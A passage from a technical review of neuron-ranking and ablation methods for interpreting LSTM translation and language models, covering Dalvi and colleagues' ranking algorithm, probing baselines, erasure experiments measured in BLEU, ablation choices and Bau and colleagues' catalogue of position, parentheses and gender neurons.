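For one label, the ranking sorts neurons by the absolute value of their weights. As with correlations between models, the sign doesn't matter.

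To rank neurons for a whole tag set, Dalvi and colleagues merge the ranked lists for its labels using what they call weight mass, the sum of a label's absolute weights. Their Algorithm 1 starts with a small share of the mass, such as 1%. For each label, it takes neurons from the top of the list until they account for that share, and it puts all of these neurons at the head of the merged ranking. It then raises the share step by step to 100%, appending any new neurons each time.

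Here is an invented example with five neurons and two tags from a larger set. The numbers in brackets are each neuron's share of the tag's weight mass.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Weight mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.15 (3%) | −4.1 (82%) | 0.3 (6%) | 0.05 (1%) | 0.4 (8%) | 5.0 |
| Noun | 0.7 (35%) | 0.1 (5%) | −0.6 (30%) | 0.4 (20%) | 0.2 (10%) | 2.0 |

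In steps of 20%, and counting the neuron that crosses the threshold as NeuroX does, the merge runs as follows:

| Share of mass | Neurons for month | Neurons for noun | Added to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 1, 3 | none |
| 80% | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 100% | all | all | 5 |

Neurons 1 and 2 share first place, followed by 3, 4 and 5. Adding up each neuron's absolute weights would have given the order 2, 3, 1, 5, 4, because the month tag has larger weights overall and would have dominated the sums. Using shares prevents this. It also makes a rare tag count as much as a common one, and a tag spread over many neurons, like the noun tag here, contributes more neurons to the middle of the ranking.

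Neurons that enter the merged ranking at the same step are in arbitrary order. Every tag contributes at least one neuron at the first step, so with 45 tags, a common number for English, the first batch can hold up to 45 neurons. The ranking can therefore identify a group of neurons important for parts of speech, but not the single most important one.

The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the neuron. A neuron that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs a weight of 5 to shift a score as much as one that varies between −0.5 and 0.5 with a weight of 1. The first neuron would therefore rank higher for the same contribution, although the penalties work against this by discouraging large weights. As with LinReg, rescaling the neurons first would remove the problem, but Dalvi and colleagues don't mention doing so.

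### Does the classifier beat a lookup table?

The weights are worth reading only if the classifier has learned something about the labels. Dalvi and colleagues compared it with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. The baseline ignores context completely. These are the accuracies in percent:

| | French part of speech | French morphology | English part of speech | English semantics | German part of speech | German morphology |
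|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.8 | 89.5 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 89.3 | 83.7 |
| Translation model | 93.2 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
| Language model | 92.4 | 90.1 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |

Two of the twelve classifiers do worse than the baseline, a lookup table. The paper mentions only one of them, for French parts of speech from the language model. Its table also shows a lower score for French morphology from the translation model, with 88.0% against the baseline's 89.5%.

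Several of the other improvements over the baseline are small. Using the translation model's activations removes about 23% of the baseline's errors for English parts of speech and only about 6% for French. The reduction is larger for English semantic tags (37%) and German parts of speech (40%).

If the margin is thin, the classifier may mostly be recognising individual words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts, so a classifier could learn the tags only by memorising words. A linear classifier on ELMo's first LSTM layer still got 71.2% of the random tags right, compared with 97.2% of the real parts of speech. In UN text, a neuron could get a large weight for the noun tag because it helps to pick out the very frequent words "committee" and "resolution", not because it responds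 to nouns in general.

The weights may still be useful, because the classifier and the baseline may fail on different words. A classifier that uses context well but sometimes confuses rare words could score the same as the lookup table. Accuracy on words that take different tags in different sentences, such as "supports", would be more informative than overall accuracy. Still, the French rankings from the translation model rest on weaker evidence than the German part-of-speech ranking.

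The QCRI group used Hewitt and Liang's test in later work on pretrained language models. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier using all 3,072 of ELMo's neurons was about 20 points more accurate on real part-of-speech tags than on random tags. With only the top 368 neurons, the difference rose to about 39 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. This suggests that the selected neurons have more to do with grammar than with word identity, though a classifier using any smaller set of neurons also has less room to memorise.

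### Masking most of the neurons

Dalvi and colleagues checked the rankings in two ways. First, they set all but the top or bottom 10%, 15% or 20% of neurons to zero in the test data and measured the trained classifier's accuracy again, without retraining it. Second, they trained a new classifier on the selected neurons alone. The table gives the results for 10%, as percentages of words tagged correctly.

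| Model and tags | All neurons | Masked: top | Masked: bottom | Retrained: top | Retrained: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation models** | | | | | |
| English part of speech | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| French part of speech | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| German part of speech | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| English semantics | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
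| French morphology | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| German morphology | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| **Language models** | | | | | |
| English part of speech | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| French part of speech | 92.4 | 41.6 | 23.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| German part of speech | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| English semantics | 86.0 | 49.7 | 21.9 | 78.9 | 67.8 |
| French morphology | 90.1 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
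| German morphology | 86.5 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 78.3 | 66.1 |

With the other neurons masked, the top neurons predict parts of speech and semantic tags far more accurately than the bottom ones. For English parts of speech in the translation model, accuracy with the top neurons rises from 69.8% to 78.3% and then 84.1% as the share of neurons kept grows to 15% and then 20%. Accuracy with the bottom neurons rises only from 15.8% to 17.9% and then 21.5%. The researchers conclude that the ranking is correct for the task.

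But the masking test was almost certain to give this result, because the bottom neurons are the ones to which the classifier gives tiny weights. When only those neurons are left, every word gets nearly the same scores. The accuracy of 15.8% is close to the 14.3% that the classifier reached in the grid search when the penalties had flattened its weights. The test confirms that Algorithm 1 sorts the weights sensibly, but it can't show that the bottom neurons lack information or that the translation model uses the top ones. Showing that the translation model uses the top neurons requires erasing them in that model.

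Morphological tagging does badly even with the top neurons. Keeping the top 10% gives only 25.2% for French and 21.8% for German, and keeping the top 20% gives 56.3% and 53.2%. Fine-grained tags seem to depend on many more neurons than broad ones do.

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues made the gap between top and bottom neurons part of the method. They had found it cumbersome and error-prone to choose the penalties by hand, so they scored each pair of values automatically:

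$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \alpha(A_t - A_b) - \beta(A_z - A_l)$$

$A_t$ and $A_b$ are the masked accuracies with the top and bottom 20% of neurons, $A_z$ is the accuracy without penalties, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with them. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5. With values like those in the 2018 paper for English parts of speech, the gap between $A_t$ and $A_b$ contributes about 31 points, while the loss of accuracy from $A_z$ to $A_l$ subtracts only 0.3, so the search mainly favors a large gap. This is a reasonable way to get a sharp ranking, but because the search selects for the gap, a large gap is poor evidence that the ranking is good.

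### Why the retrained bottom neurons do so well

A new classifier trained on the bottom 10% of neurons tags 80.6% of English words correctly, compared with 15.8% under masking. Its accuracy is within 8.5 points of that of a classifier trained on the top 10%. With 20% of the neurons, the gap narrows to 4 points (91.2% for the top and 87.2% for the bottom). Dalvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the information is distributed across the encoder, though unevenly.

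A neuron can get a low weight because another neuron encodes the same property with less noise. Suppose two neurons both average 0.5 for present-tense verbs and −0.5 for past-tense verbs, but one has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other has noise of 0.3. The best classifier using both gives the cleaner neuron nine times as much weight. The noisier neuron then ranks far lower, even though it would classify about 95% of the verbs correctly on its own. The L1 penalty shrinks small weights further, so it tends to push such useful but redundant neurons toward the bottom of the ranking.

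The bottom 10% is also a large group, about 200 neurons, so a retrained classifier can add up their signals for a tag even if each is faint. The tags are also easy to predict from word identity alone. The lookup table gets 91.6% of English parts of speech right, so any set of neurons that distinguishes the common words will get many of the tags right.

The 2018 experiments included no random set of neurons, which would show whether the top neurons are unusually good or the bottom ones unusually bad. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) added one for BERT and other Transformers in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*. A part-of-speech classifier trained on all of BERT's neurons reached 96.2%. With 5% of the neurons (about 500), it reached 95.9% using the top ones, 94.1% using random ones and 93.2% using the bottom ones. The ranking helps, but choosing neurons at random instead of taking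 the top ones lowered the result by less than two points.

The choice of neurons matters more when fewer are used. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise one part of speech at a time in BERT, on data where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Random sets of 30 neurons averaged 81%, compared with 95% for the best-scoring ranking, which used the L2 penalty. With 100 neurons, the figures were 92% and 98%. Because random sets also score well, high accuracy after retraining may reflect what the new classifier can learn more than the quality of the ranking. Later critics developed this objection.

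### Translation models and language models

Dalvi and colleagues also used the retrained classifiers to test whether translation models spread information more widely than language models. Averaged over part-of-speech and semantic tags, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by 12.8 points in the translation models and by 25.5 points in the language models. Because a small gap implies that information is widely spread, they speculate that translation models distribute it more. They add that the architecture could be responsible, since their translation encoder reads each sentence in both directions and their language model reads it in only one.

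That caveat could reverse the conclusion. If the language model had the same number of layers and the same state size as the translation model, dropping one direction would leave it with about 1,000 neurons instead of 2,000. Its top 10% would then be about 100 neurons, against 200 in the translation model, which gives a retrained classifier less information. To compare the models at about 200 neurons each, we should use the language models' results for 20%. Their average gap is then 9.9 points, smaller than the translation models' 12.8.

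There is some reason to compare models using equal numbers of neurons rather than equal shares. Durrani and colleagues found in 2020 that 400 neurons in BERT and 368 in ELMo were enough to come within half a point of the full model's accuracy in predicting parts of speech. These numbers are similar, but they are 4% of BERT's neurons and 12% of ELMo's, so comparing shares would make BERT seem to concentrate the information three times as much as ELMo.

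The German part-of-speech result also has a large effect on the language models' average. Its gap between top and bottom neurons is 45.5 points, and without it the average gap falls from 25.5 to 18.8. A fair test would use translation and language models that have the same number of neurons and read in the same direction.

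## Testing a ranking by erasing neurons

If a ranking puts the important neurons first, erasing neurons from the top of the list should damage the translation more than erasing the same number from the bottom. Both translation papers test their rankings this way.

### How the erasure works

Bau and colleagues first run the encoder on the source sentence as usual. They then set the chosen neurons to zero in the encoder's state for every source word, let the decoder translate from the altered states, and compute BLEU. They repeat this with more and more neurons, once starting from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, to get two curves of BLEU against the number of neurons erased.

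An LSTM computes each state from the one before, so zeroing a neuron while the encoder is running would change the other neurons at every later word. Erasing neurons after the encoder finishes leaves the others at their normal values, so any loss comes from the decoder working without the erased ones. Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons in both encoder layers. A first-layer neuron affects the attention mechanism only through the second layer, so erasing it mainly tests how much the second layer depends on it.

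SVCCA ranks directions, which have no single entry to set to zero. Bau and colleagues erase them by projecting the activations onto the directions that remain:

$$E' = E\,C\,(C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top$$

$E$ has a row for each word and a column for each neuron. $C$ has a column for each SVCCA direction except the first or last $k$, which are erased. The formula replaces each word's activations with the closest combination of the remaining directions. For example, if there are two neurons and the only remaining direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activations (1, 0) become (0.36, 0.48), so both neurons change but neither is set to zero.

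Erasing five directions by projection is a harsher test than zeroing five neurons, because projection removes information more thoroughly. The new activations depend only on $EC$, the values of the remaining directions, and CCA chooses directions whose values are uncorrelated with each other, so no linear combination of the new activations can recover any of the erased directions. When a single neuron is zeroed, other neurons that correlate with it still carry much of the same information.

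### The losses in BLEU

| Study and ranking | What they erased | Loss in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues: MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg | Top 50 of 500 neurons (10%) | 15–20 |
| | Bottom 50 (10%) | 2–3 |
| Bau and colleagues: SVCCA | Top 5 directions (1%) | About 15 |
| Dalvi and colleagues: signed version of MaxCorr | Top 50 of about 2,000 neurons (2.5%) | 15–20 |
| | Bottom 50 (2.5%) | 0.5 |

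Bau and colleagues' figures are for an English-Spanish model, but they found similar trends for other language pairs. In the published version of their paper, they also report the same pattern when the ranking comes from checkpoints of a single training run. Dalvi and colleagues found the pattern in all three of their translation directions.

In both studies, erasing the top-ranked neurons does far more damage than erasing the bottom-ranked ones, enough to ruin a translation system. Dalvi and colleagues found only a small loss from erasing the bottom 50, although neurons without counterparts in other models could have been vital to their own model. If even one of the 50 were indispensable to translation in general, erasing them all would probably have lowered the score by more than half a point.

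The two papers agree well on the lowest-ranked neurons once we allow for the size of the encoders. In both, erasing each percent of the neurons lowers the score by about 0.2 or 0.3 points. For the highest-ranked neurons, erasing 2.5% in Dalvi and colleagues' encoder does the same damage as erasing 10% in Bau and colleagues'. This might mean that importance is more concentrated in the larger encoder, but the models also differ in their inputs and reading direction, and some of Dalvi and colleagues' neurons are in the first layer.

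LinReg's ranking favors neurons with low variance, so its top neurons might merely stay close to zero. The LinReg erasure result is partial evidence against this, because erasing such neurons would do almost nothing. But the top neurons could still be nearly constant at some value far from zero. Erasing them would then do damage even though they carry little information about the sentence.

For language models, Dalvi and colleagues measured perplexity instead of BLEU:

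$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives each actual word $w_t$ of a text, based on the words before it. A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better. Erasing the top neurons raised perplexity much more than erasing the bottom ones. The ranking therefore also works for a model that has no separate decoder and does a different task.

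### Comparison with other rankings

A simpler explanation for the damage is that the top neurons have large activations, so zeroing them changes the decoder's input more. If a neuron's activation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, setting it to zero changes it by $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ in mean square, whether or not the neuron encodes anything meaningful.

Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons within a single model, by variance and by distance from the mean. These two rankings share few top neurons with the cross-model ranking. In a German-English model, erasing neurons by either ranking did less damage than erasing them in the cross-model order, whether the researchers started with the highest values or the lowest. Large activations are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the damage done by the cross-model order. Ranking neurons by $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ would test this more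 directly, because a neuron that always stays near 0.8 has almost no variance, but zeroing it changes every state.

Dalvi and colleagues also erased neurons in an English-French model using the linguistic classifiers' rankings. Erasing the top neurons for parts of speech or semantic tags did less damage than erasing the top cross-model neurons, but more than erasing the bottom ones. Erasing the top semantic neurons did slightly more damage than erasing the top part-of-speech neurons. They expected erasing the classifiers' top neurons to do less damage than erasing the top cross-model neurons, because each classifier selects neurons for its own tagging task and translation requires more than tagging.

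Erasing neurons in a random order would probably also give results between those of erasing from the top and from the bottom of a good ranking, and neither paper compares its rankings with a random one. The result therefore shows that the neurons useful to a tagger matter less to translation than the most widely shared neurons do, but not that they matter more than average. Later experiments on BERT address that question more directly.

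### Do single units matter?

The erasure experiments came during a dispute in computer vision. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) erased units from image classifiers. Networks that had memorised randomly labelled images lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images also withstood erasure better than the five that did worst. These results suggested that networks that do better on new images depend less on any single unit.

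They also asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. For each unit, they calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from erasing a unit was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

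Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy is the wrong measure for a specialised unit. They erased a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, these two losses amount to only about 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, erasing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

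The largest of 365 changes in accuracy could be due to chance, just as the best of many correlations can be. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues erased random directions instead of units, by rotating a layer's activations at random, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating them back. Erasing units lowered accuracy on individual classes more than erasing random directions did. The affected classes also made sense. For example, erasing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

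Zhou and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. They too found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but it was a good predictor of the unit's largest effect on any one class. A later study of image networks, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), similarly found that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

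BLEU is an average over a whole test set, so Zhou and colleagues' objection also applies to it. A neuron that handles parentheses could be essential in the few sentences that contain them and still barely affect the score. Some of the bottom-ranked neurons that seem harmless to erase could have a narrow role like this. Scoring one construction at a time, such as the tense of translated verbs, would be the equivalent of measuring accuracy by class.

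The translation papers also report losses for groups of neurons. Erasing 50 neurons causes a loss of 15 to 20 points, which shows that a small part of the encoder matters a great deal. The loss could come from a handful of those neurons or from all 50 together, so it doesn't show whether single neurons matter.

### Zero is also a value

Erasing a neuron is meant to remove its contribution, but the decoder still receives a number in its place. One of Dalvi and colleagues' neurons, number 1903, tracks a word's position, with strongly negative values at the beginning of a sentence, values close to zero in the middle, and strongly positive values at the end. Setting it to zero gives every word, including the first and the last, the value that normally goes with the middle of a sentence.

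Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing an activation: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one or leave it with a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Zeroing the position neuron has both effects, and if other position neurons remain, their values for the first word will contradict the zero.

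Dalvi and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues for the practice of setting units to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that this did less damage than setting units to their mean activation, probably because the units in their networks can't be negative and are at zero when their feature is absent. An LSTM neuron can take any value between −1 and 1, so zero needn't mean that its feature is absent, and it is a very unusual value for a neuron that usually stays around −0.7.

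How much false information zero adds can even depend on the word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value $v$ on a scale between a component's activations on two contrasting inputs:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations, and $\Delta$ is the activation on the contrasting input minus the activation on the original input. At $\lambda = 1$ the component's activation is unchanged, at $\lambda = 0$ it is the same for both inputs, and at $\lambda = -1$ it is the activation from the contrasting input.

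Suppose a tense neuron has a value of 0.5 for present-tense verbs and −0.1 for past-tense ones, so the midpoint is 0.2. For a present-tense verb, $\Delta$ is −0.6, and setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -0.67$, which moves it most of the way to its past-tense value. For a past-tense verb, $\Delta$ is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.67, so the neuron still indicates the past tense fairly clearly. Zeroing it would therefore damage translations of present-tense verbs far more than those of past-tense verbs, although the neuron is equally informative about both tenses.

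Researchers have proposed alternatives, including the neuron's mean and its activation on some other input, which is called resampling. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the neuron's most common value, based on the observation that activations often have a clear peak. Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. Because a constant carries no information about the input, any further damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

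They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which the model must identify who received an object. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the mean. Most of the apparent importance under zeroing was therefore spoofing. Their components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than an LSTM neuron, so these percentages don't carry over to the translation models, but they show that spoofing can account for a large share of a component's apparent importance.

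The difference between the top and the bottom of the translation rankings may well remain under a different method of erasing neurons. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared replacing parts of a Transformer with zero, mean and resampled values. The results were within seven points of each other when it removed the parts that a prediction needed, but they differed widely when it kept only a small circuit and replaced everything else. In one test of the second kind, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and only 3% with resampled values. Erasing 50 neurons out of 500 is closer to the first case, while the far end of an erasure curve, where only a few neurons are left, is closer to the second.

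### What a drop in BLEU leaves open

A large loss shows that the erased neurons carried information the decoder uses, but not what that information was. A translation loses BLEU if its words are in the wrong order, if it has the wrong verbs, or if it stops halfway. Many of the top MinCorr neurons track position, so erasing the top neurons could cause a 15-point loss mainly by removing information about position in the sentence. In that case the loss would not be evidence that single neurons encode grammar. BLEU also can't fall below zero, so once the output is nonsense, erasing more neurons has little measurable effect, however important they are.

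A small loss is also ambiguous because the decoder may still have another copy of the information the erased neuron carried. Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout, which switches off random units during training, encourages such copies. Their networks trained with dropout withstood erasure up to roughly the share of units that dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated quickly.

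Later work on Transformers found that other components can also compensate for an erased one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that a later attention layer appeared to compensate when researchers erased an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this in many later layers of several models, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components already counteract the erased one in the intact model, and that erasing it removes the signal they were opposing rather than activating anything new. They found that 68 of the 81 components they examined responded in proportion to the change, as this account predicts.

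Bau and colleagues' procedure leaves less room for compensation, because the encoder has already finished and only the decoder can adjust. But redundancy can still affect comparisons between the top and bottom of a ranking. If ten pieces of information were each stored in five identical neurons, erasing all five copies of one piece would destroy it, while erasing one copy of each of five pieces would destroy nothing, even though all 50 neurons are equally important. A cross-model ranking tends to put copies next to each other, since neurons with the same activations get the same score. If widely shared features have more copies, the top 50 neurons may include every copy of some features, while the bottom 50 are mostly unrelated. Part of the gap in BLEU could then reflect which neurons the researchers erased together.

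Erasing neurons one at a time wouldn't solve this, because it misses every neuron that has a copy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead finds backups by scoring components again after erasing others. A similar test for the translation models would erase one highly ranked neuron, rank the rest by the further loss caused by erasing each one, and check whether a neuron that seemed unimportant before now ranks highly.

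## Working out what a highly ranked neuron responds to

To find out what the top-ranked neurons respond to, Bau and colleagues compared each neuron's activations with known properties of the words, such as their position in the sentence or their part of speech. They calculated the share of a neuron's variance explained by position or word identity, built small classifiers that predict a label from one neuron, and looked at the activations directly.

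### Explained variance

If a neuron tracks position, its activations on the tenth word of different sentences should be similar. To measure this, we group the test words by position and calculate how much of the neuron's variance disappears within the groups:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g \sum_{t \in g} (x_t - \bar{x}_g)^2}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation on word $t$, $\bar{x}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{x}_g$ is the average within group $g$. The same formula gives the share explained by word identity if each group contains all occurrences of one word, such as "committee".

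Here is an invented example with two sentences, "States advise agencies" and "Agencies advise states":

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | States: −0.8 | advise: 0.1 | agencies: 0.7 |
| Second sentence | Agencies: −0.6 | advise: −0.1 | states: 0.7 |

The overall average is 0, and the squared deviations from it sum to 2.00. Squared deviations from each position's average sum to 0.04, so position explains 98% of the variance. Squared deviations from each word's average sum to 1.99, so word identity explains 0.5%. Unlike a correlation with position, this measure would also detect a neuron that is active only on the fifth word.

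The two percentages can add up to more than 100 because position and word identity are related. For example, a full stop usually comes last in a sentence. In the English-Spanish model, position explains 77% of neuron 124's variance and word identity explains 48%.

Rare words inflate the figure for word identity. If a word occurs only once, the neuron's activation on it equals the group average, so the formula counts that activation as fully explained. In a text of $n$ words, $k$ of them distinct, even a neuron unrelated to word identity would score about $(k-1)/(n-1)$.

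We can estimate the size of this effect. *The United Nations Parallel Corpus v1.0* (Ziemski, Junczys-Dowmunt and Pouliquen) describes a test set of 4,000 sentences. English sentences in the fully aligned part of the corpus average about 29 words, counting punctuation, so the test set has roughly 118,000 words. If 7,000 of them are distinct, chance alone explains about 6% of the variance. The true share can't be much higher, because the lowest word-identity figure in Bau and colleagues' catalogue of top neurons is also 6%. Much of the 10% for a position neuron such as 464 could therefore be due to chance, but correcting for chance would lower a figure of 94% by only about half a percentage point.

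### A classifier for one neuron

Some properties depend on more than the word or its position, such as whether the word is inside parentheses. For these, Bau and colleagues used a Gaussian mixture model with one bell curve per class. They calculated the mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ of the neuron's activations for each class $c$. The classifier then assigns a word with activation $x$ to the class with the highest value of

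$$\pi_c \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_c} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the weight of the class. This requires only averages, so it is cheap to repeat for all 500 neurons. The curves can also have different widths, which allows the classifier to pick out a middle range of activations as well as high or low ones. An automatic tagger, spaCy, supplied the linguistic labels.

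Accuracy is a poor score when one class is rare. If 5% of words are inside parentheses, a classifier that always answers "outside" is 95% accurate. Bau and colleagues therefore mostly report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of words labelled "inside" that really are inside) with recall $R$ (the share of the inside words that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A high F1 is hard to reach for a rare class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 words are inside parentheses, and the classifier correctly labels about 98% of the words in each class. It finds 49 of the 50 but also mislabels 22 of the other 950, so its F1 is only 0.81.

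### Heat maps and word lists

A heat map is a sentence in which the background color of each word shows the neuron's activation. Bau and colleagues use red for positive activations and blue for negative, while their group's toolkit, NeuroX, uses the reverse. Some of their heat maps show the first five or ten sentences of the test set, so the researchers didn't choose those sentences to suit their interpretation, although they did choose the neurons.

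The NeuroX toolkit also lists the words that activate a neuron most. Its current code measures how many standard deviations each activation is from the neuron's mean, ignores the sign, and averages over all occurrences of each word. Ignoring the sign puts words with activations far above the mean and words with activations far below it on the same list. The code also sets no minimum number of occurrences, so a word that appears once can rank first.

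Dalvi and colleagues give the top ten words for three neurons in an English-French model. One list contains only numbers. Another contains nine months, with "presidential" in sixth place. The third is mostly negations, such as "no", "nothing" and "neither", but also includes "whether" and "appeal". The exceptions might have occurred in unusual contexts, or the neurons might respond to something broader than months or negation.

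Naming a neuron also takes some judgement. In one list in their catalogue, Bau and colleagues label neuron 228 "unknown". In another, they describe it as possibly detecting determiners, with the same five example words.

### What each ranking finds

The catalogue covers the top 20 neurons or directions of each ranking for one English-Spanish model. They divide as follows, depending on whether position or word identity explains at least half of the variance:

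| Ranking | Position | Word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinCorr | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| MaxCorr | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| LinReg | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 18 | 1 |

The neurons that MinCorr ranks highest mostly track position. To rank high, a neuron needs a counterpart in every other model, and position is useful for translating into any language and for copying. It is also simple enough for a single neuron to track. Position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, one of the top two by MinCorr.

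LinReg and SVCCA, which combine several neurons, mostly find word identity. Every encoder has to represent the word it is reading, but each can divide the word's many properties among its neurons differently. Bau and colleagues conclude that information about the current word is often spread across several neurons. For example, neuron 317 responds to "a", "an" and "one" and ranks seventh by LinReg, but it isn't in the top 20 by MaxCorr or MinCorr, probably because other models use several neurons to represent this distinction.

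MaxCorr gives the most varied list, because a neuron can rank highly by matching well with one neuron in one other model. The seven neurons in its last column mostly respond to context. Three track noun phrases, one tracks parentheses and one tracks dates. Another is active on verbs and their auxiliaries, and the seventh on several words after "and" or "or". Among the neurons that depend on the word itself, neuron 133 detects adjectives with an F1 of 0.56, and neuron 120 detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.85.

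Neuron 269, ranked 14th, responds to the grammatical gender of an English noun's Spanish translation. It is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose translations are feminine, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. The encoder reads only English, where these nouns have no gender, so it must have learned the distinction because the decoder needs it. The six nouns have the same genders in French, so the neuron's best match could be in either a French or a Spanish model. An auto-encoder doesn't need the distinction, which may be why the neuron is missing from MinCorr's top 20.

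Position neurons were not a surprise. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) had already found neurons in translation models that track length, which helps a decoder stop at the right point. In their toolkit paper, Dalvi and colleagues report that neurons for sentence length and the end of the sentence were the most salient across their translation models. Position neurons also occur in GPT-2, according to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024).

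These lists also suggest that the damage in the erasure experiments came from more than the loss of position information. MaxCorr has only four position neurons in its top 20 and MinCorr has 13, yet erasing the top 50 of either ranking did similar damage. However, MaxCorr's next 30 neurons could include many more that track position.

### Parentheses and noun phrases

In each of the 15 translation models, Bau and colleagues looked for the neuron that best detects words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. The best neuron's F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 in the preprint and from 0.35 to 0.81 in the published version. In most models, the second-best neuron did far worse. For example, in one English-Russian model the best neuron scored 0.81 and the second-best 0.15. The property therefore seems to be fairly localised.

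The two exceptions are a French model, whose two best neurons score 0.35 and 0.33, and an Arabic model, whose two best score 0.45 and 0.41. The preprint names a different neuron as the best in each of these models. Other models with the same design and target language have a clear parentheses neuron, so whether a property ends up in a single neuron can vary from one training run to the next.

In the other 13 models, the parentheses neuron ranks between 6th and 38th out of 500 by MaxCorr. Its ranks are lower by MinCorr (35th to 119th) and mostly lower by LinReg (15th to 116th). In the two exceptional models, the best neuron ranks only 85th and 228th by MaxCorr. This is expected if MaxCorr picks out neurons that have a close counterpart in another model.

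Noun phrases are harder to detect because their boundaries depend on how words combine. The task is to classify each word as beginning, inside, or outside a noun phrase. The best neuron in one English-Spanish model is positive on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on later words, such as "Regional" in "the Regional Service Centre". It classifies 78% of words correctly.

Across the 15 models, the best neuron's accuracy ranges from 64% to 78%, and it ranks in the top 50 by MaxCorr in 12 of them. Bau and colleagues don't give the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, so it's hard to say how good the lower scores are. All nine models for Spanish, French and Arabic score at least 70%, while the six for Russian and Chinese score 64% to 67%. Perhaps this is because Spanish, French and Arabic have definite articles and usually put adjectives after the noun, so the decoder has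 to add or rearrange words within a noun phrase more often.

### The tense neuron

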